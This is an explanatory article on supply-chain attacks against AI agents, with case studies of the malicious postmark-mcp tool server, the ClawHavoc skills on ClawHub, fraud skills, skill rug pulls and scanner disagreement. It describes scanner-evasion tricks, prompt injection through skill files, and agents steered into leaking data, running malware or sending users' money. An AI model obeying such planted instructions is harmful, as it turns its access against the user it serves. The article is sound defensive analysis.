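# Compromised plugins, packages and tool servers as a cause of AI agent failures

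## How third-party parts enter an AI agent

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions and software carries them out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps track of earlier turns, plans towards a goal, and changes its environment by calling tools or messaging other agents. Developers and users rarely write all of an agent's software themselves. They add parts that strangers wrote, often from public catalogues, and a bad part can make the agent do harm even if the model reasoned correctly. Security engineers use the term supply-chain compromise for an attack that reaches its victims through a component they chose to install. A careless update to a component can also do damage this way, without an attacker.

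### One invoice, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small design studio asks an assistant on her laptop to email the March invoice to a client. Her request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model is a trained network that takes in text and produces text, so it needs the harness to open a file or reach a mail provider. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

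The harness sends the model her request, the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are actions the model can call. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Under MCP, each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists its inputs. To save space, Claude Code can load only the tool names and each server's general instructions at first, then load a tool's full schema when the model needs it. The studio's list includes a tool for sending email, so the model writes a call to it with the client's address, a short message and the invoice file. The MCP specification describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model can find and call them based on its own interpretation of the context.

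The call goes back to the harness, which passes it to a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent. The harness may ask the owner for approval first. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but it lets application developers decide how to ask. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) conclude from existing research that this approval step is the main defence against risky actions and often the only one.

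The tool server then logs in to the studio's mail provider, sends the message and returns a line of text to report success. The harness adds that line to the conversation, and the model reads it and tells the owner that the invoice has gone. Several people's code has run by then, and the model has had only part of the process in view:

| Step | Whose code runs | With whose permissions | What the model can see |
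|---|---|---|---|
| The harness receives the request | The harness maker's | The owner's account on the laptop | Nothing yet |
| The model picks a tool | The model vendor's | None on the laptop | The request, the conversation, the tool's name, description and inputs |
| The harness passes on the call | The harness maker's | The owner's account | The call it wrote |
| The tool server acts | The server author's, and that of every package the server uses | The owner's account if the server is local; its operator's machine and the access she granted if it is remote | Nothing |
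| The mail provider sends the message | The mail provider's | The studio's mail account | Nothing |
| The result comes back | The server author's, then the harness maker's | As for the server and the harness | The text of the result |

The separation is partly deliberate. Under the Model Context Protocol, the full conversation stays with the host (the application that contains the harness), and a server should receive only the information it needs and have no view into other servers. This protects the owner's conversation from a server that might otherwise read it. It also means the model receives only the server's own account of its actions. If the server sent a second copy of the invoice to someone else and reported only the first, no text in the conversation would show it.

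The rule also restricts a local server less than it may appear to. The protocol governs the messages between host and server, but a local server is an ordinary program on the laptop. Claude Code, for example, saves each session's transcript as a file in the user's home folder, and a program with the user's permissions can normally open that file.

### The parts and how they arrive

Tool servers can be remote or local. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the user connects by entering a web address and, in many cases, signing in. The operator can change the software at any time without changing anything on the user's computer. A local server is a program that runs on the user's own machine. To install one, the user adds a command to a settings file, and the harness runs that command to start the server.

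The official tutorial for the Model Context Protocol uses a command that downloads a file-handling server from a public registry, with a flag that skips the installation prompt. The protocol's maintainers warn there that the server has the permissions of the user's account and can do anything with files that the user could do by hand. The command also lists the folders the server may use, but it passes this list to the server itself, so the limit holds only if the server's code enforces it.

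A package is a unit of reusable code that a developer fetches from a registry such as npm, for JavaScript, or PyPI, for Python. Local tool servers often come as packages. A package usually needs other packages, called its dependencies, and those have dependencies of their own. The studio's email server might use a package that lays out invoices, which uses a small package that turns amounts into words. The studio's owner has never heard of the small package, and perhaps the email server's author hasn't either, but the installer fetches it with the rest and its code runs with the same permissions as the server.

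Maintainers update packages by publishing new versions. Developers often declare a range of acceptable versions for a dependency, so two installations a week apart can fetch different code. Some commands specify the newest release, including the one Anthropic gives beginners for adding a local server that controls a web browser. Developers can instead pin a dependency to one exact version or content hash (a fingerprint computed from the files) so that it doesn't change without their knowledge. A pinned dependency also doesn't receive fixes until someone updates the pin.

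A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The user copies the folder into place or fetches it from a catalogue, and an update replaces its files. In Claude Code, the main file is a text document that the harness loads when the skill seems relevant or the user asks for it. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) defines a skill as S = (M, W, P, T, V), where M is the description an agent uses to find the skill, W is the workflow, P is the permissions it needs, T is the tools it calls, and V is its origin and version record. An update can change any one of these without changing the others, so a skill can still be described as an invoice template after its workflow has been changed to do something else. Badhe and Tiwari add that an agent may use an updated skill in later runs without anyone reviewing it.

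An extension or plugin is an add-on that a user installs into an editor or an agent, usually with the user's own permissions. Many editors fetch new versions of extensions in the background. A Claude Code plugin can bundle skills, tool servers, subagents (helper agents with a narrower job) and hooks, which are actions such as shell commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. Before accepting a plugin, users see a list of what it will add. For plugins from outside Anthropic's official catalogue, they may see only a notice that the components will become known at installation. Claude Code also installs any plugins that the chosen one declares as dependencies.

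Users install packages, skills, extensions and tool servers from public catalogues called marketplaces or registries. Some catalogue operators check the components they list, but anyone can open a marketplace for Claude Code plugins. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, this requires only a code repository or web address with a correctly formatted index file. Anthropic turns automatic updates on by default for most of its official marketplaces and off for third-party ones. Neither default is safe in every case, because automatic updates deliver tampered code as quickly as repairs. A component that was harmless when the user approved it can become harmful in a later version, which security writers call a rug pull.

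### The code route and the text route

A bad component can do harm in two ways. The first is the code route, in which the component itself runs harmful code. For example, a new version of the small package that turns amounts into words could still do its job but also read the studio's saved mail password and send it to a stranger. The model would still pick the right tool, and the client would still get the right invoice. An approval prompt for the email would not help, because the owner would see nothing wrong with the email and approve it. The harmful code might also have run as soon as the server started, before the model called any tool. Harmful code in a plugin's hook would take the code route too, since a hook runs at a fixed moment whatever the model does.

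On the text route, the component supplies text that changes the model's decisions. For example, a skill for chasing late payments might have sensible instructions except for one sentence, which tells the agent to attach the studio's full client list to every reminder. The skill's folder contains no harmful code, but the model treats the sentence as part of the job and writes a tool call with the list attached. An uncompromised email server then sends it.

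This is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. The material can be a web page, an email or the output of a tool. Researchers call it tool poisoning when the text is in a tool's own description. Skills are hard to defend because users install them for the agent to follow, whereas a model should treat a web page only as something to read. The hostile sentence in a skill also appears among dozens of legitimate instructions. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026), advice for plugin maintainers from the software company Red Hat, ranks injection through skill files as the most dangerous surface a plugin has and one with no automated defence.

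The code route existed well before agents did, and much of what programmers learned from dealing with malicious packages still applies. The text route has no close counterpart in ordinary software, because an ordinary program only stores or displays a description and does not act on its content.

Prompt injection most closely resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never runs the surname as a command. A language model offers no such separation. *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, from the trade news site ITPro, quotes an official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who explained that a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions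 and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text. He thought it very possible that prompt injection will never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does.

The NCSC prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported that the traditional fixes for that problem do not carry over to language models. Claude Code, in the mode where it runs most actions without asking, scans tool results for suspicious content and has a second model review the first model's proposed actions. Such measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they do not keep instructions and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC tells designers to treat the remaining risk as ongoing and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools.

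Checks built for packages do not close the gap either. A signature can show that a skill's files are the ones its publisher released, but Badhe and Tiwari point out that it does not show how a model will interpret the sentences in them.

### Three questions and two kinds of cause

To compare one failure with another, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. What was altered or faulty? It may be a package, a tool's description, a skill's instructions, or the account of a publisher whom everybody trusted.
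2. Did the harm pass through the model's decisions, or around them?
3. Would a model that made no mistakes have prevented it?

The last two are separate because a harm can pass through the model's decisions without being the model's error. For example, an email tool may be described as sending a message, while its code also forwards a copy to the tool's author. The model's decision to call the tool contributes to the harm, but the model had no means of checking the description, and a flawless model would have made the same call. The client list is different because a model that weighed the odd sentence against the owner's request could have left the list out.

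A model that makes no mistakes is therefore one that reasons correctly from what it has in view and gives each piece of text the authority it deserves, even though it doesn't know everything. More would count as a mistake if an agent had a package's source code open before installing it than if it had seen only the name. Badhe and Tiwari similarly assume that the language model and the operating system work correctly, so whatever still goes wrong must come from the skills and the way people distribute them.

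The answers affect the choice of remedy. Chu argues that a defence at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another, so training a model to resist hostile text would not make the password theft any harder. Attacks that cross several layers give defenders more than one chance to detect them.

Most investigations find several causes. In the case of the stolen password, a new version of a small package contained the code that took it. The server's author had not pinned that package, the owner kept her mail password in a file that any program on her laptop could read, and nobody was monitoring what the laptop sent out. If any one of these had been different, the theft would have failed or been discovered sooner. Each is a contributing cause, a condition that made the harm possible, more likely or worse. The root cause is the one that investigators name as the cause to correct.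 Choosing it takes judgement, because the people involved can correct different things. A registry would probably name the malicious release and remove it, while the server's author might reasonably name the missing pin. Naming the model would be wrong, because a studio that bought a better one would still be exposed to the same kind of theft.

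## postmark-mcp: a tool server that copied users' email

In September 2025 a developer published an imitation of Postmark's tool server on npm, and a later version secretly copied an outside address on every email it sent. Postmark delivers email such as receipts and newsletters for businesses. It had written the original server so that AI agents could send mail through a customer's account. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates that server's code repository to 5 June 2025.

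Postmark offered this server on the code-sharing site GitHub but had not put it on npm, so anyone could take the name postmark-mcp there. The official instructions, as copied in Glama's directory listing *postmark-mcp*, show settings that run a file the user has already downloaded. People who preferred to install tool servers by name from npm would have found only the imitation.

### Fifteen harmless versions and one added line

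The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, counts fifteen earlier versions that did only what they were supposed to do. In 1.0.16 the developer added a single line that put an outside address in the BCC (blind carbon copy) field of each outgoing email, which other recipients can't see. According to *postmark-mcp*, a scan of the package by the security company ReversingLabs, version 1.0.18 was also malicious.

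Koi's monitoring software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then read the code. They contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

Two public databases listed the package the next day. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records that it turned malicious in version 1.0.16. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) classifies it as embedded malicious code and shows no CVE number, the usual identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. The ReversingLabs page also reports no known vulnerabilities, beside its malware warning. A vulnerability is normally an accidental flaw, so a company that checked its packages only against a list of CVEs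 would have found nothing wrong with this one.

Postmark said publicly that it had no involvement with the package and that its own email service was unaffected. It told users to remove the package, search their email logs for suspicious activity and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. Users had to remove the package themselves because deleting a package from npm only stops new downloads, so installed copies kept copying their email.

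### One email through the altered server

Suppose the owner of the design studio had installed version 1.0.16 and asked her assistant to send a client a payment reminder. The model would call the sendEmail tool with the client's address, a subject and the text, and the server on her laptop would receive the call.

The server's code builds the message from the sender's address in the settings and the recipient, subject and text in the model's call. The added line then puts the outside address in the BCC field. The server submits the message to Postmark with the owner's token, a secret key that authorises sending from her account. The request is correctly formed and the key is valid, so Postmark delivers the reminder to the client and a copy to the outside address. The server reports success, and the model replies to the owner that the reminder has been sent.

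The agent's log of this session would contain:

- the owner's request;
- the name, description and inputs of the sendEmail tool;
- the model's call, with the client's address, the subject and the text;
- the owner's approval, if the harness asked for it;
- the server's message that it had sent the email;
- the model's reply to the owner.

Every entry in this log is accurate, but none includes the outside address, because the server added it after the model had written the call and left it out of the result. An investigator with only this log would conclude that the agent had done what its user wanted, which would be true of the model's own actions.

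Koi is not entirely consistent on this point. Its report says that an assistant can't detect the BCC field, but also that an assistant will copy everything to a random address if a tool's instructions call for it. The second description fits an attack through text that the model reads, but this package added the BCC in its own code and didn't need to persuade the model.

The added line was visible to anyone who opened the package's files on the laptop. Postmark's servers had delivered the copies, so the customer's email records there should also show the extra recipient, and both Koi and Postmark told users to check their email logs. The tool server's own log would be less reliable because the server's author decides what goes into it. Even a legitimate server's log may not help much, because Postmark later changed its official server to mask email addresses in logs by default, which protects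 customers' privacy but could also hide an unfamiliar recipient.

Blocking the server's connections to unknown websites would not have stopped the copying either, because the server only had to contact Postmark, which it also needed for its legitimate work.

The added line copied only messages sent through this tool, not the studio's inbox or the mail its staff sent from other programs. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* implied a broader theft by describing email tool servers as having access to all email traffic. The line also did not allow the server to reset passwords, although Infosecurity Magazine wrote that it did. Koi pointed out that the copied messages might include password-reset emails, and that a stranger who received one in time might be able to use its link.

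### What was counted and what was estimated

The firmest figure is the download count, which The Hacker News puts at 1,643 across all versions, including the harmless ones. It doesn't measure how many people used the package, because one developer may download it several times, and automated scanners and registry mirrors download packages too.

The widely repeated figure of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is an estimate, and Koi presents it as a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and supposed that 20% were in active use, which gave 300 organisations. It then supposed that each one sent between 10 and 50 emails a day:

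1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day; 300 × 50 = 15,000 emails a day

Koi offers no measurements to support the 20% or the 10 to 50 emails. If 5% of the downloads were in active use, the same calculation would give 750 to 3,750 emails a day. The calculation also treats each active download as a separate organisation running an altered version, though some downloads were of harmless versions and others were probably repeats. The estimate could be too low, since a company can download a package once and share it among many staff, but most of the doubtful assumptions make it too high.

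The package was uploaded on 15 September and deleted by about 25 September, so 1,500 downloads a week and 1,643 in total describe nearly the same downloads. The weekly figure doesn't show sustained use. Infosecurity Magazine gave the base of the estimate as 15,000 users, but a fifth of that would be 3,000, not the 300 organisations it reported.

Postmark could presumably produce a better number by searching for the outside address, because the copies went out through its own systems. Postmark gave no count in its statement, and neither it nor Koi names an affected customer. The code worked and the package had more than a thousand downloads, so some real mail very likely reached the address, but nobody has published evidence of how much.

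### Whether it was the first

Koi called the package "the world's first sighting of a real world malicious MCP server". Infosecurity Magazine wrote only that it could be the first. Koi sells software that blocks such packages, so it had a commercial reason to make the stronger claim.

The claim can be checked against MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research non-profit MITRE. ATLAS labels a case an exercise if researchers demonstrated the attack, and an incident if somebody carried it out. It lists two earlier cases involving MCP servers as exercises. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated a server whose tool description carried hidden instructions, and in June researchers at Backslash Security built one that passed hostile text from a web page to Cursor, an AI code editor.

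An earlier incident involved a tampered agent component, though it was a code editor extension and not an MCP server. In July 2025 an attacker altered Amazon's Q extension by adding instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.

So the claim holds if "first" means the first malicious MCP server that anyone publicly reported finding outside a demonstration. An earlier one may have existed, since a server that copies email without leaving a trace in the agent's log could go unnoticed for a long time. Koi found this one only because it was watching for changes in packages.

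### Change after approval

A rug pull works because a user's approval of a tool server is usually tied to its name, not its code. According to ATLAS, attackers have a reason to wait before adding malicious code, because new tools attract extra scrutiny and scanning that a later update may avoid.

Some harnesses could request the user's approval again whenever a tool's description or inputs change. That would catch some attacks made through a tool's text, but it would not have caught this one. The added line was the only change in version 1.0.16, so the model and the user would have seen the same description and inputs as before.

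The altered version of postmark-mcp appeared two days after the first upload, according to dates from The Hacker News. Most accounts describe a slower change. Koi writes of a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, and wonders whether the developer had money troubles. MITRE ATLAS says the attacker waited until the package passed 1,000 downloads a week. Two days is too short for either account. The ReversingLabs scan also suggests a short life, since it flagged the package as recently published and found no other packages that depended on it. Koi also says that the developer copied Postmark's code and took its name, which looks more like a plan from the start than a later decision.

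The timing affects how well the case illustrates code changing after approval. People who installed the package on 15 or 16 September and later updated it approved harmless code and then received harmful code. People who first installed it the following week got the harmful code immediately. The short gap between the dates suggests that many victims, perhaps most, were in the second group.

### What pinning would have prevented

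Pinning a package to one exact version would have helped some of these users and not others:

| What the user did | Effect of the pin |
|---|---|
| Installed and pinned a harmless version before 17 September | The altered code would not arrive until the user moved the pin |
| Moved the pin to 1.0.16 after comparing the two versions | The comparison would show the added line |
| Moved the pin to 1.0.16 without looking | The theft would begin on that day |
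| First installed the package after 17 September and pinned it | The pin would keep the altered version in place |

Pinning a version fixes which code runs, but somebody still has to decide whether that code is safe. According to ITPro, Koi advised users to confirm that a server comes from the official repository, review its source code and check the changes in every update. The first check would have protected everyone in the table, since Postmark's repository never contained the added line. The other two take time and some skill, and the owner of a small design studio would probably do neither.

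Postmark now publishes its official server on npm as @activecampaign/postmark-mcp. ActiveCampaign is Postmark's parent company, and the part before the slash, called a scope, is reserved for the account that owns it. This makes the real server easier to recognise. However, Postmark's quick-start settings don't specify a version, so new users get whichever release is current.

A scope also gives no protection when attackers compromise the official package itself. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* lists as malicious three versions of a tool server published under the official scope of Postman, an unrelated company that makes tools for software developers. Users who checked the publisher's name would have found it correct, but pinning an earlier version would have protected them.

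Attackers have also kept publishing imitations under unclaimed package names. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) recorded a package, mcp-server-postgres, that imitated a database tool server and ran its harmful code during installation. Pinning that package would not have helped, because the harm began before any agent could use it.

Pins work best when they include a content hash, because someone else can take over a name. MITRE ATLAS describes a demonstration by the security team Unit 42, whose researchers took over abandoned author names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Systems that referred to a model only by name could then load the researchers' replacement, which would not have matched a hash of the original files. Pinning also works only if the installer installs the pinned version. A plugin flaw, discussed alongside the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace,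 prevented that.

### The ATLAS record

MITRE ATLAS added the case on 31 March 2026 as AML.CS0053, "Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration". ATLAS classifies the case as an incident, dates it to September 2025 and lists the attacker as "Unknown Bad Actor". Koi had identified the developer as a software engineer in Paris with an established public profile.

The record divides the attack into nine steps:

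1. The attacker publishes a working server on npm under Postmark's name.
2. The attacker adds an address to the BCC line in the code.
3. The attacker publishes the altered version.
4. By waiting for users to adopt a harmless version first, the attacker avoids the checks made on new tools.
5. Organisations upgrade and receive the altered version.
6. The altered server stays in place in their agents' settings.
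7. A user tells an agent to use the tool, and the malicious code runs.
8. The full email goes to the attacker through the BCC line.
9. The copied mail exposes clients' private information or an organisation's client list.

ATLAS lists no prompt injection among the steps of the postmark-mcp case. It does list one in its record of the Invariant Labs demonstration, where the model read and followed hostile text. This difference affects how taxonomies classify the postmark-mcp case, which is discussed later.

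The record cites only Koi's report, so it repeats some of that report's weaknesses. Its fourth step relies on a period of growing trust, which the two-day gap makes doubtful. The summary also says the attacker took email from users of Postmark's MCP server, but the first step makes clear that they were using an imitation. A reader who saw only the summary might look for the fault in Postmark's code.

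## ClawHub and skills.sh: malicious skills in public marketplaces

OpenClaw, formerly called Clawdbot and Moltbot (The Hacker News, 2026), is an open-source AI agent that people run on their own computers. ClawHub is its official marketplace for skills. Attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub within weeks of its launch in January 2026. In the Cline case, discussed later, an attacker installed OpenClaw itself on other people's machines.

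Users give OpenClaw broad access so that it can act for them. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, lists the usual permissions: running terminal commands, reading and changing files, and holding keys to services such as GitHub and Amazon's cloud. Many users also connect their email, calendars and WhatsApp. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found no isolation between a skill and the agent's own authority. An installed skill can therefore act through any account the agent has signed in to.

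An agent reads only a skill's short description at the start of a session and loads the main file, SKILL.md, when a request matches that description (Guo, Jia and colleagues, *MalSkillBench*, 2026).

ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reports that it had fewer than 2,000 skills at launch, and by the end of May it had more than 67,000.

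### Fake installers and hidden scripts

Antiy dates the first malicious skill to 27 January and the first mass upload to 31 January, when seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. Koi (2026), the company that found the altered postmark-mcp package, disclosed the attack on 1 February and attributed 335 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

These skills offered things that OpenClaw's early users wanted, such as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers and links to Google Workspace. Another 29 had names that were misspellings or close variants of "ClawHub". According to Antiy, the attackers wrote 500 to 700 lines of convincing documentation, probably with an AI model's help. They told readers, under a heading such as "Prerequisites", to install a helper program before using the skill.

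The helper program was malware. Windows users received a password-protected archive, which antivirus software can't scan, and Mac users received a command to paste into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals sell for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

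The reports differ on who carried out the instruction. Antiy describes people being tricked into downloading the file or pasting the command themselves, while Unit 42 describes skills that instructed the agent to run it. The same document could lead to either outcome, because an agent might pass the step on to its user or carry it out itself. The model contributed little or nothing to the harm if the user pasted the command. If the agent ran it, a better model might have prevented the infection by flagging that a video summariser should not need a program from a stranger's account.

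Koi found six other malicious skills that it did not count as part of ClawHavoc. Three used a different fake installer. Two were working tools for searching a prediction market, with a harmful line about 180 lines into the code. That line ran whenever someone searched, and it gave the attacker live control of the machine. Koi suggests that the attacker put the line there because reviewers tend to focus on installation steps. The sixth skill, rankaj, posed as a weather tool but read OpenClaw's configuration file, where users keep their keys for paid AI services, and sent the contents to an outside address.

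The last three skills carried out their attacks through code. The model would receive a request for the weather and a script that supplied it, and would have no reason to refuse unless it had read the script.

Guo and colleagues later collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors and found that 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite. Only twelve (1.7%) targeted the agent's own instructions or goals. One of these described the agent as a "sovereign" being and rewrote its stated purpose, and another ordered the agent to run commands without explaining them. A skill called project-init instead used its setup script to add a hook to Claude Code's settings. The hook made every later session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never called on the skill again.

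### Reconciling the counts

Published counts of malicious skills run from 49 to 1,184, and most of the difference comes from what each team searched and what it accepted as proof:

| Count | Date in 2026 | What the team searched | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | Skills found in an audit and validated by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
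| Koi, update | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | Skills found by continued scanning | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's upload history, including removed skills | Packages identified by its analysts | 1,184 (no total given) |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 February | 98,380 skills from two registries | Skills with confirmed harmful behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |

Antiy's count of 1,184 is the largest because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. Most of the 1,184 were no longer among the 3,498 skills that Antiy found still on the site, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives 34%, does not measure the share of the site's skills that were malicious.

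Later writers have also applied Antiy's total to the campaign Koi described. Tencent, for example, writes that ClawHavoc released 1,184 malicious skills in late January. Koi used that name for only 335 skills. Antiy's total includes rankaj and one of the prediction-market tools, both of which Koi had kept separate from ClawHavoc. Antiy's timeline also lists only 386 malicious uploads on 31 January, which means many of the 1,184 must have come in February.

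*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of malicious skills about 75 times smaller than Koi's first one. The study used a stricter test, which a revised version, *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describes as searching the skills for suspicious patterns and then running the candidates to check their behavior. Such a test might miss a skill whose malware server had gone offline. The study also covers many more skills, drawn from two registries. Liu, Chen and colleagues submitted the paper within a week of the mass upload, so they may have collected many of the skills before it.

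Some smaller audits gave figures in between. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556 public OpenClaw skills. Snyk (2026), a software security company, announced 1,467 "malicious payloads" in a headline, but Guo and colleagues give its confirmed number as 76 among 3,984 skills scanned. The headline figure would be 37% of those skills, while the confirmed figure is 1.9%, the same share as in *ClawdPwned*. SlowMist, a blockchain security company, counted 472, between Koi's two totals.

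These numbers don't measure how many attackers there were. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, or 90%, often as near-identical copies under slightly different names. In the stricter study, 86 of the 157 confirmed skills came from a single upload that imitated well-known brands. Koi's 11.9% is probably the best estimate of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious on 1 February, but it is a poor guide to skills in general because one busy account could move it by several points in a day.

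### The marketplace's response

ClawHub's operators began by removing malicious skills and letting users report them. They automatically hid any skill that three different users had reported. Antiy considered these measures necessary but far from sufficient. Its list included 60 malicious packages from one uploader that were still available on 5 February and had 14,285 downloads in total.

ClawHub then introduced automatic screening. Google's VirusTotal service checks a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines. In ClawScan, the marketplace's own review, a language model weighs the scanner results against information about the publisher and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

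The attackers adapted by putting their malware on external websites, which VirusTotal's scans of the skills didn't cover. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 skills that contained no malware but sent users to convincing imitation websites that hosted it.

Unit 42 examined the marketplace between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. Two were presented as assistants for TradingView, a market charting site, and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to deliver a different password stealer from a new server. ClawHub's automatic audit had passed one of them and given no verdict on the other. A third skill, omnicogg, had its harmful command at the start of a text file, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal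 reported this one clean. Another security company, JFrog, had disclosed the skill in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.

The five skills, among tens of thousands, show that the screening could miss an attack that researchers had described in detail three months earlier. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because Unit 42 did not report how many malicious skills the screening had stopped. Unit 42 and Koi are not fully independent sources, since Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills and now lists Koi's software among its products. However, ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

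### Fraud through the agent

The other two skills identified by Unit 42 made money for their publishers by giving the agent instructions, without installing malware.

The skill money-radar was presented as an adviser on overseas financial products for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever a user asked a question, its instructions told the agent to first download a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website. The products included brokerages, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and each had a referral link that earned the publisher a commission. The instructions told the agent to always use those links.

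Suppose a user in Singapore asked which broker charged the least to buy American shares. The agent would choose from the publisher's list and answer in its usual helpful tone, and the user would take it for impartial advice. The publisher could promote a different broker the next day by editing the list. The installed skill would stay the same, so pinning it or checking its hash would not detect the change.

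Unit 42 calls this deceptive monetisation and keeps the term financial fraud for the other skill, letssendit. That skill recruited agents into a scheme to inflate the price of a meme token, a cryptocurrency with little value beyond its popularity. It worked in four steps:

1. Agents with the skill installed paid cryptocurrency into a wallet that the operator controlled.
2. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought the new token at its lowest price, before giving any to the agents.
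3. The token went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand.
4. The operator could then sell at the higher price, leaving the later buyers with the loss.

This is a pump-and-dump scheme in which the buyers are software agents. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents joined or how much money anyone lost, so the case shows how the scheme works but not how much damage it did.

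An antivirus engine has little to detect in either skill, because a finance skill may legitimately download a product list and a trading skill may legitimately make a payment. These skills were harmful because their actions served someone other than the user, and both relied on the model's decisions. A model that made no mistakes could have stopped letssendit by refusing to send its user's money to a stranger without clear consent. With money-radar, it could at least have told the user that the links earned someone a commission, because the skill's instructions mentioned the tracking. But it could not have known which better products the publisher had left off the list.

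### Altered clones on skills.sh

Like ClawHub, skills.sh is a large catalogue of skills, and its skills work with several agents. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* puts it at more than a million entries. In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported cloned skills there that had changed after gaining installs. The skills in one family had more than 1.7 million installs in total.

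This is a rug pull, as in the postmark-mcp case. A clone is more useful to an attacker than a new skill because it already does something useful and its documentation is genuine. Someone who reads the clone carefully before installing it will find nothing wrong.

The 1.7 million installs are not a count of victims. Repeat and automated installs can inflate the total, as with postmark-mcp's downloads, and one person may install several clones from the same family. People who installed a clone before the change were exposed only if they later received the altered version. Even then, the text of a slide-making skill normally has no effect unless someone asks for slides. A model may also ignore or refuse the altered instructions.

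The same caution applies to the 14,285 downloads that Antiy counted, because downloading a ClawHavoc skill did no harm until someone followed the fake prerequisite. Install counts can still help investigators decide which skill to examine first. Estimating the number of victims would require other evidence, such as connections to the attacker's server or reports of stolen accounts.

### Three scanners and little agreement

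ClawHub's operators published unusually detailed data on their screening in *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which compares the results of three scanners on the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal looks for known malware. Static analysis searches text and code for risky patterns, such as commands that read passwords, without running the code. NVIDIA's SkillSpector partly uses a language model to judge whether a skill's instructions and permissions are risky.

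At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but only one scanner flagged 29,153 of them, or 81.9%. All three flagged just 468, which is 0.69% of all the skills. To compare two scanners, Koc and colleagues divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. For VirusTotal and static analysis:

Both flagged: 586

Either flagged: 5,225 + 4,434 − 586 = 9,073

Overlap: 586 ÷ 9,073 = 6.5%

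The highest overlap for any pair was 10.4%. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. No pair scored above 0.082.

These figures overstate how much the scanners disagree. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills, nearly half the marketplace, while each of the others flagged fewer than 8%. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but even if it had flagged all of them, their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5%. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged, so the 81.9% mostly reflects how often SkillSpector flags a skill.

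It raises so many because it flags risk, whether or not the skill does anything wrong. One skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files received the maximum risk score of 100, but ClawScan labelled it clean because it disclosed what it did. A controller for Roku television devices, published by a known OpenClaw maintainer, was labelled suspicious because it could also take commands through channels that its description did not properly explain.

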